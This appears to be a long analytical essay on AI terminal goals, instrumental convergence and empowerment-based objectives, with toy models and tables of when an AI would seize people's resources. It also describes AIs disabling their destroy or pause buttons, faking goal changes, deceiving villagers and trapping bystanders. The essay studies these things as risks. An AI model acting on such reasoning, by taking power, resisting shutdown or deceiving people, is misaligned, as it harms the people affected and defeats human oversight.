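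In Hollerith's discussions, a commenter called Carl remarked that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to avoid being made to follow goal system zero. Hollerith replied that an agent has the same reason to avoid being given almost any other new goal. His example was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Hollerith thought an agent was more likely to drift into goal system zero than into this alternative, though he expected that a well-engineered AI would hardly ever change its terminal goals. His reply seems right, since Carl's remark shows only that an agent tends to keep whatever goal it has. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If that is correct, Carl's remark is weaker still.

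The difference over when to spend power affects people most. People use their abilities to get things they enjoy, which often uses up energy, materials and time. A world-capacity maximiser would spend 10 units of energy to gain 20 later, but it would not spend 10 on a concert unless the concert made the audience more capable. It values people's ability to build a dam whether or not they want one. It could therefore give people great power and still have a reason to stop them using that power for anything except gaining more.

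### Who ends up with the power

Suppose the units in the three-plan example measure prediction and control together, and the two sides' capacities add without overlapping. "Share" then gives the world 100 units, a successful seizure gives it 90, and a failed seizure or "Hand over" gives it 60.

The world-capacity maximiser chooses "Share", even if it is certain a seizure would succeed, because unlike the paperclip maximiser it counts the 50 units that people would lose. It also rejects "Hand over", since people would get only 10 units from resources that give the AI 50. If people could get 60 units from those resources, "Hand over" would give the world 110 units, so the AI would give up everything it had.

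Its restraint towards people depends on a similar comparison. Suppose the AI could get 60 units from the people's resources instead of 40. A successful seizure would bring the world's total to 110, and a failed one would still leave 60. With a chance of success *p*, the AI prefers "Seize" to "Share" when

110 × *p* + 60 × (1 − *p*) > 100

This is true when *p* exceeds 40/50, or 0.8. The next table gives the threshold for other yields, and the threshold for a paperclip maximiser whose output equals its capacity.

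| Units the AI gets from the people's resources | World total after a successful seizure | Threshold for the world-capacity maximiser | Threshold for the paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | Never seizes power | 0.56 |
| 50 | 100 | Never does better than "Share" | 0.50 |
| 60 | 110 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 550 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

An AI that is neutral about who holds power therefore still has a reason to take people's resources if it could use them efficiently enough to add more to the world's capacity to predict and control than the struggle would destroy.

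The last row shows that, surprisingly, the world-capacity maximiser takes bigger risks than the paperclip maximiser once the AI can get more than 250 units from the people's resources. It loses less by failing, because people would still have 60 units, which count towards its goal, whereas a paperclip maximiser that fails loses everything it cares about.

Yields that high are plausible if the AI plans much better than people do, or if the goal counts every bit of computer memory. The yield would also tend to rise as technology improved. An AI that would get only 40 units from the people's resources today would honestly prefer "Share". Ten years later, like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, it might prefer "Seize" without any change in its goal.

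Hollerith accepted something close to this conclusion. He wrote that after an explosion of machine intelligence "the humans are obsolete", and that what replaces them will be very different. Until then, he thought, people's experiences matter only because knowing about them helps predict and control how useful people are.

In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler reaches a similar view by considering competition. Some writers want to build superintelligent AIs that must obey people. Tyler replies that dependence on humans could become a handicap, since humans travel badly in space and an AI that looked after them might stay on one planet, exposed to large meteorites. If such an AI ever met an alien civilisation without these attachments, he expects one would eventually displace the other. He reports that Hollerith called departures from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants".

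Tyler admits that such a meeting is unlikely any time soon. His argument is also weaker than it seems, because an AI that cared about people would have its own reasons to build defences and settle other planets, and it could leave most people at home while it did so. It might give up little by leaving them the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But a world-capacity maximiser has no other goal to weigh against even a small gain. It would leave the Earth to people only if their resources added at least as much to the world's total capacity in their hands as in its own, or if taking those resources would lose more capacity than it gained.

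One peaceful way for the AI to increase the total is to make people more capable. Suppose it could use 10 of its units to teach people, who would gain 20. The AI would then have 40 units and people 70, so the world would have 110. A successful seizure that yields 60 units would give the same total, but a seizure could fail, so the AI would teach. A paperclip maximiser would not teach if its output depended only on its own capacity, and neither would an empowerment maximiser that got nothing in return. But teaching protects people only while it raises the total more than replacing them would, and a machine may take fewer resources to improve than a person.

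A designer might try to protect people by making each extra unit count for less the more its holder already has, for example by adding up the square roots of the holders' capacities. If people count as one holder and the AI as another, "Share" scores about 14.1 and a successful seizure about 9.5. A seizure could then beat sharing only if the AI got more than 150 units from the people's resources.

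However, this rule gives the AI a reason to divide itself into copies, because the same capacity scores more when more holders share it. If the AI splits its capacity equally among nine copies, and each copy counts as a holder, "Share" scores about 28.3 and a seizure that brings it 90 units scores about 28.5. The AI would therefore seize power if it were certain to succeed, even though the world's total capacity would fall from 100 to 90 units. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide which systems count as separate holders, or give people's capacity a special weight. The second option would mean the goal was no longer neutral about who holds power.

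## Whether shared means should become ends

Hollerith thought that being useful for other goals was a bad reason to make something a terminal goal, but a blogger who wrote as Roko thought it an excellent one. In 2008 he gave the name "universal instrumental values" to the things nearly every agent finds useful, and proposed that people should value them for their own sake. Other writers predict that competition will leave AIs with goals like these, whether or not anyone ought to have them.

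### Roko's argument

One can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- Some means help agents to achieve almost any terminal goal.
- Which means these are is a fact about agents in general. It does not depend on who is asking or on how humans happened to evolve.
- A terminal goal based on a fact like this is better than one that appeals only to some agents.
- People should therefore adopt these means as terminal goals.

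Many people who accept instrumental convergence would agree with the first two premises and still value the means only for what they help achieve. Roko treated them as ends because he preferred universal goals to relative ones. He thought his values were more objective than those listed by the philosopher William Frankena, which include life, health, pleasure and knowledge.

He wanted the idea to make transhumanism, a philosophy that favours using technology to overcome human limits, more precise. He did not want anyone to build it into a powerful AI. For the first self-improving AI, he recommended the values people already have, for example through coherent extrapolated volition, because he considered a brand new philosophical idea "far too dangerous".

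### Driving with no destination

In *Invisible Frameworks*, his August 2008 reply, Yudkowsky points out that no action is useful to every possible mind. Whatever a button does, there could be a mind whose only goal is not to press it. Roko could argue instead from what most minds would do, and Yudkowsky accepts that most would probably press a button that gave them free energy. But "most" depends on how much weight each possible mind gets and on how one divides events into kinds. The theorems on random goals depend on similar choices.

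Yudkowsky also argues that a means loses its purpose when an agent pursues it without the end it served. A car helps people buy chocolate, go to dinner parties and manufacture more cars, and every intelligent agent will find travel useful. By Roko's rule, people should therefore value driving for its own sake and drive around with no destination.

In Yudkowsky's earlier example, someone puts their car keys back after hearing that the supermarket is out of chocolate. Suppose chocolate has a utility of 1 and driving to the shop gives a 0.9 chance of getting some, so the trip is worth 0.9 as a means. If the driver also gives driving a terminal value of 0.5, the trip is worth 1.4, because the driver now counts part of its usefulness twice. This driver would turn down a guaranteed free delivery, worth only 1, and would still set off for the shop after the earthquake.

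Roko's own candidates, such as creativity, sound more attractive than driving. Yudkowsky suspects that Roko chose them because they appeal to humans, not by applying his own rule. A commenter suggested that destroying all agents with different goals might also satisfy the rule. Someone else replied that this is rarely worth the effort. But if effort is the only obstacle, destroying those agents would become a worthy terminal goal once it was easy enough.

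People do come to enjoy some means for their own sake. Learning to drive, for example, can be fun. But then the reason to value driving is that it is fun, and that reason would be just as good if no other agent ever drove.

### Why universality persuades only some agents

Roko's standard is objective in the sense that the question "How many agents do this?" has one correct answer once someone has fixed the weights and categories. Yudkowsky compares it with the standard of the Pebblesorters, imaginary beings who care only about whether the number of pebbles in a heap is prime. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, which is as objective as any fact about agents. The amount of health in a certain place can also be an objective fact. Objectivity is therefore no reason to base goals on one of these facts rather than another.

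A paperclip maximiser that learns how useful most agents find travel will travel when that leads to more paperclips, but it has no other reason to value travel. Learning that most agents do something changes the goals only of those who already care whether a goal is universal. *Invisible Frameworks* takes its title from the tendency to overlook this. Roko saw that the Pebblesorters' question was optional, but did not notice that his own question about universality was optional too.

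*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's thesis that reason and morality are independent, with the narrower terms "intelligence" and "final goals" replacing "reason" and "morality".

Roko at first objected that Yudkowsky was asking too much. He thought Yudkowsky required an objective morality to persuade every possible mind, which nothing could do, because one can write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Roko wanted to show only that reality itself picks out certain goals as special, and he suggested calling these goals "objectively canonical".

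After long thought, he accepted that the criticism was largely correct. He agreed that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, and one that can be rejected. He thought he could probably still rescue the idea of canonical goals but asked who would care. He saw what remained as a clear statement of the "techno-worship" common among transhumanists, so Yudkowsky's criticism now applied to that as well.

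Yudkowsky's reply shows that the habits of other agents do not give everyone a reason to value prediction and control for their own sake. It does not show that someone who values them this way, as they might value music, is making a mistake.

### Capability for whom?

Roko also quoted an objection from someone called Carl. Suppose Agent X wants as much suffering as possible and Agent Y wants as much pleasure as possible. Both can use the capabilities on Omohundro's list, but each wants them to go to agents that share its goal. Each would prefer that all agents together had less capability if this served its own goal better.

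Roko replied that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would reach the same idea of what is right.

Under this answer, the agents agree only in words. In isolation, X and Y both conclude "I should have more power", but each wants that power for itself, so they become rivals as soon as they meet. Both would press a button that gave free energy to whoever pressed it, but if the button always gave the energy to Y, X would want to smash it. The power that nearly all agents find useful is therefore their own, or that of agents with the same goals.

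In the three-plan example, an AI that turned this shared means into an end would want control for itself and would seize power whenever an empowerment maximiser would, whereas a world-capacity maximiser prefers "Share" whatever the odds. Getting from instrumental convergence to the world-capacity goal requires the further premise that capacity is good whoever holds it, which X and Y would both reject.

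### Natural selection and entropy

Predicting what goals AIs will have doesn't require assuming which goals are good. Many things that people want for their own sake, such as food, sex and status, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. So natural selection has turned means into ends before, and might do so again with machines.

In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler argues that evolution maximises the production of entropy, a physical measure of disorder. The title comes from Richard Dawkins, who asked in 1995 what a divine engineer would have been trying to maximise by designing living things, and answered "DNA survival". In Tyler's account, organisms find sources of order such as sunlight and food, use them to grow and reproduce, and give off heat and waste. Trees grow tall to reach the light first, and rainforests are very good at turning it into heat. Tyler prefers his answer to Dawkins's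 because it explains roughly the same things and also covers flames and other systems without genes.

In his essay on handicapped superintelligences, Tyler concludes that almost any departure from "God's utility function" would probably be a competitive weakness. But even if evolution as a whole increases entropy, that does not mean an agent does best by wanting entropy. People want food and produce waste heat without wanting it. An AI that wanted to produce entropy as fast as possible would burn its fuel at once, and a rival that saved some for defence could outlast it. Tyler himself observes that organisms store fat and plan ahead, which blind physical processes cannot do.

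Tyler also accepts that a single AI in charge of everything could steer development in any direction it chose, and he expects arbitrary goals to be fairly stable over time. His prediction therefore depends on AIs having competitors.

### When an AI would change its own goal

The standard reply to such predictions is that agents protect their goals, because they judge any new goal by the old one. Omohundro's example of a desire for revenge, added to deter attackers, is an exception. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that there are a vast number of such exceptions. In most of them, three conditions hold:

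- The AI expects to do better, by the standard of its old goal, if it changes the goal.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe what its goal is.

An AI may need to change its goal, not just its behavior, when others respond to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who can scan an agent's goals and threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes them. In a less dramatic case, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice. Once she has been nice, a purely selfish AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to be nice. The AI would do better if it could show her that it had come to dislike breaking promises.

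The three-plan example can be adapted to show when such a change pays. Suppose people can read the AI's goal and will agree to "Share" only if the AI adopts a new goal that gives it no wish to seize power. Under the new goal it would still use part of its 50 units to make paperclips, and would use the rest for people's benefit. If it keeps its old goal, people withdraw "Share", and it has to seize power or hand over. The paperclip maximiser judges all this by its old goal, with output equal to the capacity it uses:

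| Chance that a seizure succeeds | Expected paperclips from a seizure | Change of goal pays if paperclips still get more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 per cent of the AI's capacity |
| 0.3 | 27 | 54 per cent |
| 0.5 | 45 | 90 per cent |
| 0.6 | 54 | No share is enough |

A weak AI would give up most of its goal in exchange for peace, while one likely to win would give up nothing. Miller and colleagues similarly expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goal.

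An AI would gain even more by pretending to change. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The AI might also really change its goal but hide a program that later changes it back. Once it had the new goal, the AI would not want to be changed back, so Miller and colleagues expect such AIs to search themselves for such programs.

The changes they describe do not all make an AI more trustworthy or more interested in knowledge. If two agents have to agree on how to divide $100, one that cannot bear to receive less than $80 may get $80, but two such agents get nothing. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail. One whose original goal was to make paperclips might even acquire a horror of green ones, so that enemies who wanted to hurt it would make green paperclips and thereby serve that goal.

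Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, and the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The castle then falls half the time. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and only raids the fields.

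Changing a goal once can also put the original goal at risk. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. After two changes that each looked worthwhile, the former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a clause to its mixed goal that ruled out any later change that was worse by its original goal. But allies might trust it less if the clause made it easier to abandon them.

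### Competition at the edge of survival

Miller and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs compete for the resources they need to survive and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. The AIs all have the same technology and do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose these AIs meet in random pairs every day and can cooperate reliably only by showing each other suitable goals. Let *p* be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, which leaves 1 − *p* for everything else, such as paperclips. If a higher *p* brings more resources, an AI with a *p* of 0.6 will displace one with 0.5 and then lose to one with 0.7, so *p* will approach 1 unless the AIs agree to stop raising it.

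One of the three uses a similar case to teach game theory. A wizard destroys a starving city's last food, then offers to free 70 per cent of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves most. Everyone who wants to live has to outdo their neighbours, so people injure themselves until they are barely better off than if they had died. A binding limit on injuries would spare them most of this harm. AIs could also agree to cap *p*, but each would be tempted to cheat, for example by lowering its commitment to paperclips in a way that only one neighbour could see.

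Miller and colleagues stress that AIs may not converge on a single goal. If aggressive agents beat passive ones but ruin each other, a stable population may contain both. If the AIs did come to share a goal such as making paperclips, they could cooperate more easily, which would weaken the competition that was changing them. If each AI instead wanted its own survival, competition would intensify because they would all be rivals. The AIs might also keep giving their original goals a small weight, because they could refuse changes that served those goals badly, and allies might each adopt some of the other's concerns.

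Their conclusion limits what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment. They accept that almost any combination can exist in some environment, and say their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AI.

### The dispute over selection pressure

The LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026), influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, defends a broader prediction. It argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals favour greater intelligence will displace the others. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality.

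The main argument is that keeping a goal like making paperclips takes ongoing work that an AI's rivals don't have to do. As the AI's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Lumpenspace adds that human goals did not stay fixed. An urge that once led people to explore the next valley now leads them to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

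Several commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis does not address which goals would win a competition. The confusion arises partly because "strong orthogonality" has more than one meaning. Arbital uses it for the claim that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than the goal itself requires, which does not concern competition between agents. Taylor, an AI researcher whose work lumpenspace cites, finds a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's phrase "could in principle". An agent might exist for every combination of intelligence and goal, although some combinations are much more natural and likely than others.

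Lumpenspace also suggests that a highly reflective AI would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that people know their values are accidents of evolution and still care about them. The goal-preservation argument supports the commenter, since the AI would judge the discovery by the goal it already has.

Selection is a more serious threat, because it can remove agents that never wanted to change. But it can only favour one agent over another if they behave differently or need different amounts of resources. A patient paperclip maximiser would do research and gather computers for as long as its rivals did, and would make its paperclips later. If keeping its goal takes a fixed amount of resources, such as the memory needed to store a definition of "paperclip", that burden becomes negligible as the agent grows.

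An agent can keep falling further behind its rivals if its goal takes more resources as the agent grows. Suppose two agents start out equal. One grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other grows by 9 per cent because it diverts some resources to making paperclips or protecting its goal. The first is about two and a half times as large as the second after a century, and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. Goal preservation is therefore a poor defence if the competition lasts long enough and an agent cannot postpone using resources for its goal.

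Even then, the winners might not be the most intelligent agents. One commenter pointed to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings. Small programs that copied themselves quickly and picked up useful tricks from each other might outcompete a few very clever systems. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply works only if intelligence gives the same kind of control over fast-copying programs.

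Selection would also work against the world-capacity goal. An AI with that goal gives its resources to any agent that could get more capacity from them, so acting on its values can eliminate it. The goal would last only if the recipients shared it. Competition tends to favor agents that increase their own capacity, and Carl's objection also leads to this agent-relative goal.

Lumpenspace regards a single dominant AI as the strongest counterexample. An AI with a trivial goal might win before selection could change it and then prevent new rivals from arising. Lumpenspace replies that such an AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and deal with surprises, and compares it to the British Empire, which helped produce the Industrial Revolution and later stagnated and broke up.

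All these tasks require intelligence, but an AI can value it as a means to them. Empires also had foreign rivals and rulers who died, whereas an AI could compare each new copy of itself with the original. That would be harder for an AI spread across many stars, because copies light years apart could not check each other quickly. If their goals drifted, they could become competitors.

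## Human power as the goal

A designer could also make human power the AI's only terminal goal. The AI would then try to leave people able to achieve as many of their own goals as possible, and would value its own power only as a means to this.

In the three-plan example, people have 60 units of capacity under "Hand over", 50 under "Share" and none after a successful seizure, so an AI with this goal would give up everything it has. But this assumes that under "Share" the AI does nothing for people with its 50 units. If those units add more than 10 units to people's capacity, an average of 0.2 each, "Share" becomes the better plan. A useful AI with this goal would therefore usually have a reason to keep its resources and use them to help people.

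### Why the AI would need no list of values

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, also sees good news in instrumental convergence, which most writers treat as a warning. Nearly everyone's long-term plans go better with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that gives people these things helps them without knowing what they want. Someone who hopes to write an opera and someone who hopes to settle on Mars would both gain from another century of healthy life.

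He thinks a list of human values would also go out of date. He expects people to be most likely to outgrow the values that differ most from empowerment, so locking those values into an AI could be disastrous. He traces many other values to empowerment. Humans reproduce decades after birth, too late for a brain to plan every action around reproduction, so they evolved shorter-term aims, such as status and curiosity, that tend to increase their options. He counts sexual attraction as the main exception.

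Cannell also argues that an altruistic AI would be no harder to build than a selfish one, because both need a model of the world that includes themselves and others, and a way to estimate empowerment. The difference is whether the AI applies that estimate to itself or to people. But an AI that serves people also has to recognise who they are and what would count as power for them. One commenter had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. An AI might find it just as hard to extend the concept of empowerment to people in a very unfamiliar future.

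Another objection is that the AI might want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, or might brainwash them into caring more about power. People also want fun for its own sake, whatever evolutionary purpose it once served. And the values that Cannell expects to drift may determine what people eventually do with the future.

He accepts that planning for the long term favours saving over spending. He suggests either making the AI as impatient as people are, or having it learn people's values for the short term and rely on empowerment for the long term. The second remedy requires some of the value learning that the proposal was meant to avoid. He is less worried about brainwashing, because a superhuman AI could produce wealth for people more easily than it could turn them into better producers.

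### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Researchers had already tried the idea on a small scale. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to the reward of an AI assistant. In their first test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which cell the person wanted to reach. Other assistants tried to infer this from the person's moves. Each method had 100 trials:

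| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infer the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raise the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the cell the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. Raising the person's empowerment was slower, but it did not depend on guessing the goal correctly.

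Du and colleagues then had 20 volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the site. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers instead gave the copilot an extra reward for reaching positions from which random moves led to widely varying places. The volunteers landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, and 17 per cent with one trained without the extra reward. When the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing leaves fewer options.

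Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for more complicated tasks. They measure *effective* empowerment, which depends on how much the person's actual choices affect later events, not on the most influence the person could have. They also prove a connection with how well people do by their own standards:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × average reward

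Here β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions, *e* is about 2.718, and the average covers all the goals the person might have. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof requires a long horizon and assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible goals cover all states evenly. Like the theorems on random goals, this result is less informative about people whose goals follow a pattern.

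They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate a human player took the place of the person. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
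| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in all three. In the cramped room, the other two trained assistants did worse than one that acted at random.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The assistant learns to complete a text up to the next point where the person has a real decision to make, and it identifies that point from its own uncertainty about what comes next. For example, it might finish the routine opening of a letter and stop where the writer has to accept or decline an invitation.

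### A formula for one person's power

These methods mostly measure how much a person's actions affect the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead measures how many goals a person could reach. Its AI has a model of the world and of how people behave, but forms no beliefs about what anyone wants. The AI calculates a person's power in four steps.

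First, it considers a wide range of possible goals. A goal *g* is a set of states, such as all states in which the person is at home at six o'clock.

Second, it estimates how the person would rate each action *a* in state *s* if they had that goal:

Q(*s*, *g*, *a*) = E_others min_AI E[U(*s*′, *g*) + γ × V(*s*′, *g*)]

U is 1 if the next state, *s*′, achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. V is the person's estimate of their chances of achieving the goal from *s*′ onward, and γ discounts later success. "E_others" averages over what the person expects other people to do. These expectations may depend on social norms and may be wrong. "min_AI" means the person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out.

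That last assumption is deliberately unrealistic. It gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons and promising to do what the labels say. People can plan better when they know what each button does, and the AI can label the buttons without knowing which one they will want to press.

Third, the AI allows for people's limited rationality. It assumes that they act partly from habit and otherwise choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q). If β is 0, these choices are uniformly random, and as β grows, people choose the action with the highest Q more often.

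Finally, the AI estimates the probability V_e(*g*) that the person would really reach each goal by acting this way, using its own predictions about everyone's behaviour, and combines the results:

W = log₂ Σ V_e(*g*)^ζ

W is the person's power in bits. Heitzig and Potham set ζ (zeta) to 2, which favours reliable control. With a working lamp, a person can reach either of two goals for certain, so W is 1 bit. If faulty wiring reverses the result one time in ten, W falls to log₂(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. If the wiring reverses the result half the time, W is −1 bit, whereas ordinary empowerment would be zero.

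A person with limited rationality can also have too many options. Suppose β is 3 and each option achieves a different goal. A person with 5 options has 1.80 bits of power, one with 19 has 2.40, and one with 100 has only 1.51, because they pick the wrong option so often. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer all 100.

### Adding up people and years

The AI next combines everyone's power into a single reward for the present moment, U_AI, and adds up these rewards over time:

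U_AI(*s*) = −(Σ 2^(−ξ × W))^η

V_AI(*s*) = U_AI(*s*) + γ × E[V_AI(*s*′)]

The sum in the first formula includes a penalty for each person that shrinks as their power grows, so the AI gains most by helping those with the least power. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI favours them, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1. If Anna and Ben have 1 bit each, each has a penalty of ½, for a total of 1. If the AI took Anna's last bit, her penalty alone would be 1, so no amount of power given to Ben could make up for her loss.

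This protection is weaker in a larger group. If Anna, Ben and Carla have 1 bit each, the total penalty is 1.5. Taking Anna's bit to raise Ben and Carla to 3 bits each lowers it to 1.25, so the AI would do it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that no gain to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The AI would then give little weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

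The parameter η (eta) does something similar for time. When η is above 1, the AI prefers Anna having 1 bit of power today and 2 tomorrow while Ben has 2 today and 1 tomorrow to both having 1 today and 2 tomorrow. This avoids a day on which everyone has little power.

The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to (expected penalty)^(−β_AI), so it does not always choose the one with the best expected result. If it has two actions to choose from, one has twice the expected penalty of the other, and β_AI is 5, it picks the better one 32 times out of 33. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They use it because their formula is bound to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice those aspects.

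### One test and several predictions

Heitzig and Potham tested the method on a small grid where a locked door separated one simulated person from the cell they wanted to reach. The AI did not know which cell that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the formulas can produce a sequence of helpful actions in a very simple world. The test did not examine how the AI would divide power among several people, since there was only one person on the grid.

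The 2026 paper derives a revised set of formulas from axioms and works out what they imply in simple cases, without new experiments. For example, suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and a delay of one step reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI will ask for one confirmation before it obeys. By their formula, this raises the person's discounted chance of success from about 0.89 to 0.96, while a second confirmation would lower it slightly.

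The paper also considers an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases the AI disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or thinks they depend too much on the AI. An AI that overestimates how helpful it is could therefore block a pause when people most need one.

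### Power that people do not want

Many important choices reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment might try to stop them, as the copilot stopped the lander from landing.

Measuring power by the goals people can achieve helps, because having a child is one of those goals, and a couple has less power if the AI would always prevent it. But once they have decided to have a child, an AI that considers only their future options would still gain by interfering. In the example with the confirmations, the AI obeys because it committed itself in advance. An AI whose goal is human power therefore has a reason to promise obedience, but people are safe only if the promise binds it.

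Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into problems of population ethics, and one follows from their formula. If the sum covers everyone alive, even a new person with 10 bits of power adds a small penalty, so the AI has a reason to discourage births. Cannell similarly accepts that an AI devoted to a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction.

### One person's gain at another's cost

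An assistant that serves one person may harm others without intending to. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to the kind of grid that Du and colleagues had used. The user and the bystander were not rivals, and could even stand on the goal at the same time. But an assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment pushed a box into a hallway and trapped the bystander, though it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside.

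The researchers then tried 110 arrangements of the goals, and the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training. These grids had narrow passages that one box could block, so although the results show that the harm can arise easily, they don't show how common it would be elsewhere.

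Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less than with an assistant that served only them. A company that sells personal assistants might therefore prefer the version that ignores bystanders.

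Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everyone from the start and gives the most weight to those with the least power. It would discourage the assistant from trapping the bystander, but it would also make the assistant take power from strong people and give it to weak ones, whether or not they agreed.

### Changing people to raise the score

An AI can raise a person's power by changing the world or by changing the person. In the example with 19 options, raising β from 3 to 4 increases the person's power from 2.40 to 3.43 bits, because they more often choose the option they want. The AI could raise β by teaching them to think more carefully. It could also give them a drug that had the same effect, and the increase in power under the formula would be the same.

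The formula gives the AI no direct reason to change what people want, because it counts all possible goals regardless of which ones people actually have. But for the same reason, it doesn't penalize the AI for changing someone's goals as a side effect of other actions. For example, the AI would lose nothing by offering a training course that made people more capable but left them indifferent to their families.

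The AI might also deceive people about each other. Suppose a village needs a flood barrier, and each household will work on it only if it expects most of the others to. If none of them expects that, the AI could get the barrier built by telling each household that the rest had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham expect this kind of manipulation when false beliefs help people reach more goals. They suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts.

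### Gathering power in order to give it away

Cannell accepts that an altruistic AI would at first seek power for itself, much as a selfish one would. It would be hard to tell the two apart by their words or actions, so he suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings. Heitzig and Potham add that an AI could gain more power than the people it helps, for example if it shared research that only it could understand.

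The three-plan example shows when this could lead to takeover. Suppose each unit of the AI's capacity adds *k* units to what people can do. Under "Share", people then have 50 + 50*k* units. After a successful seizure, they have nothing of their own and get 90*k* units through the AI's help. After a failed seizure, they have 60 units.

| *k* | People's capacity under "Share" | People's capacity after a successful seizure | AI's choice |
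|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 9 | "Hand over", which gives people 60 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 45 | "Share" |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | "Share" |
| 1.5 | 125 | 135 | "Seize" if its chance of success is above 0.87 |
| 2 | 150 | 180 | "Seize" if its chance of success is above 0.75 |
| 5 | 300 | 450 | "Seize" if its chance of success is above 0.62 |

When *k* is above 1.25, the AI can do more for people by taking their resources than by leaving them in charge. It would be a benevolent ruler, and people could reach more goals than before, but only while it kept helping them.

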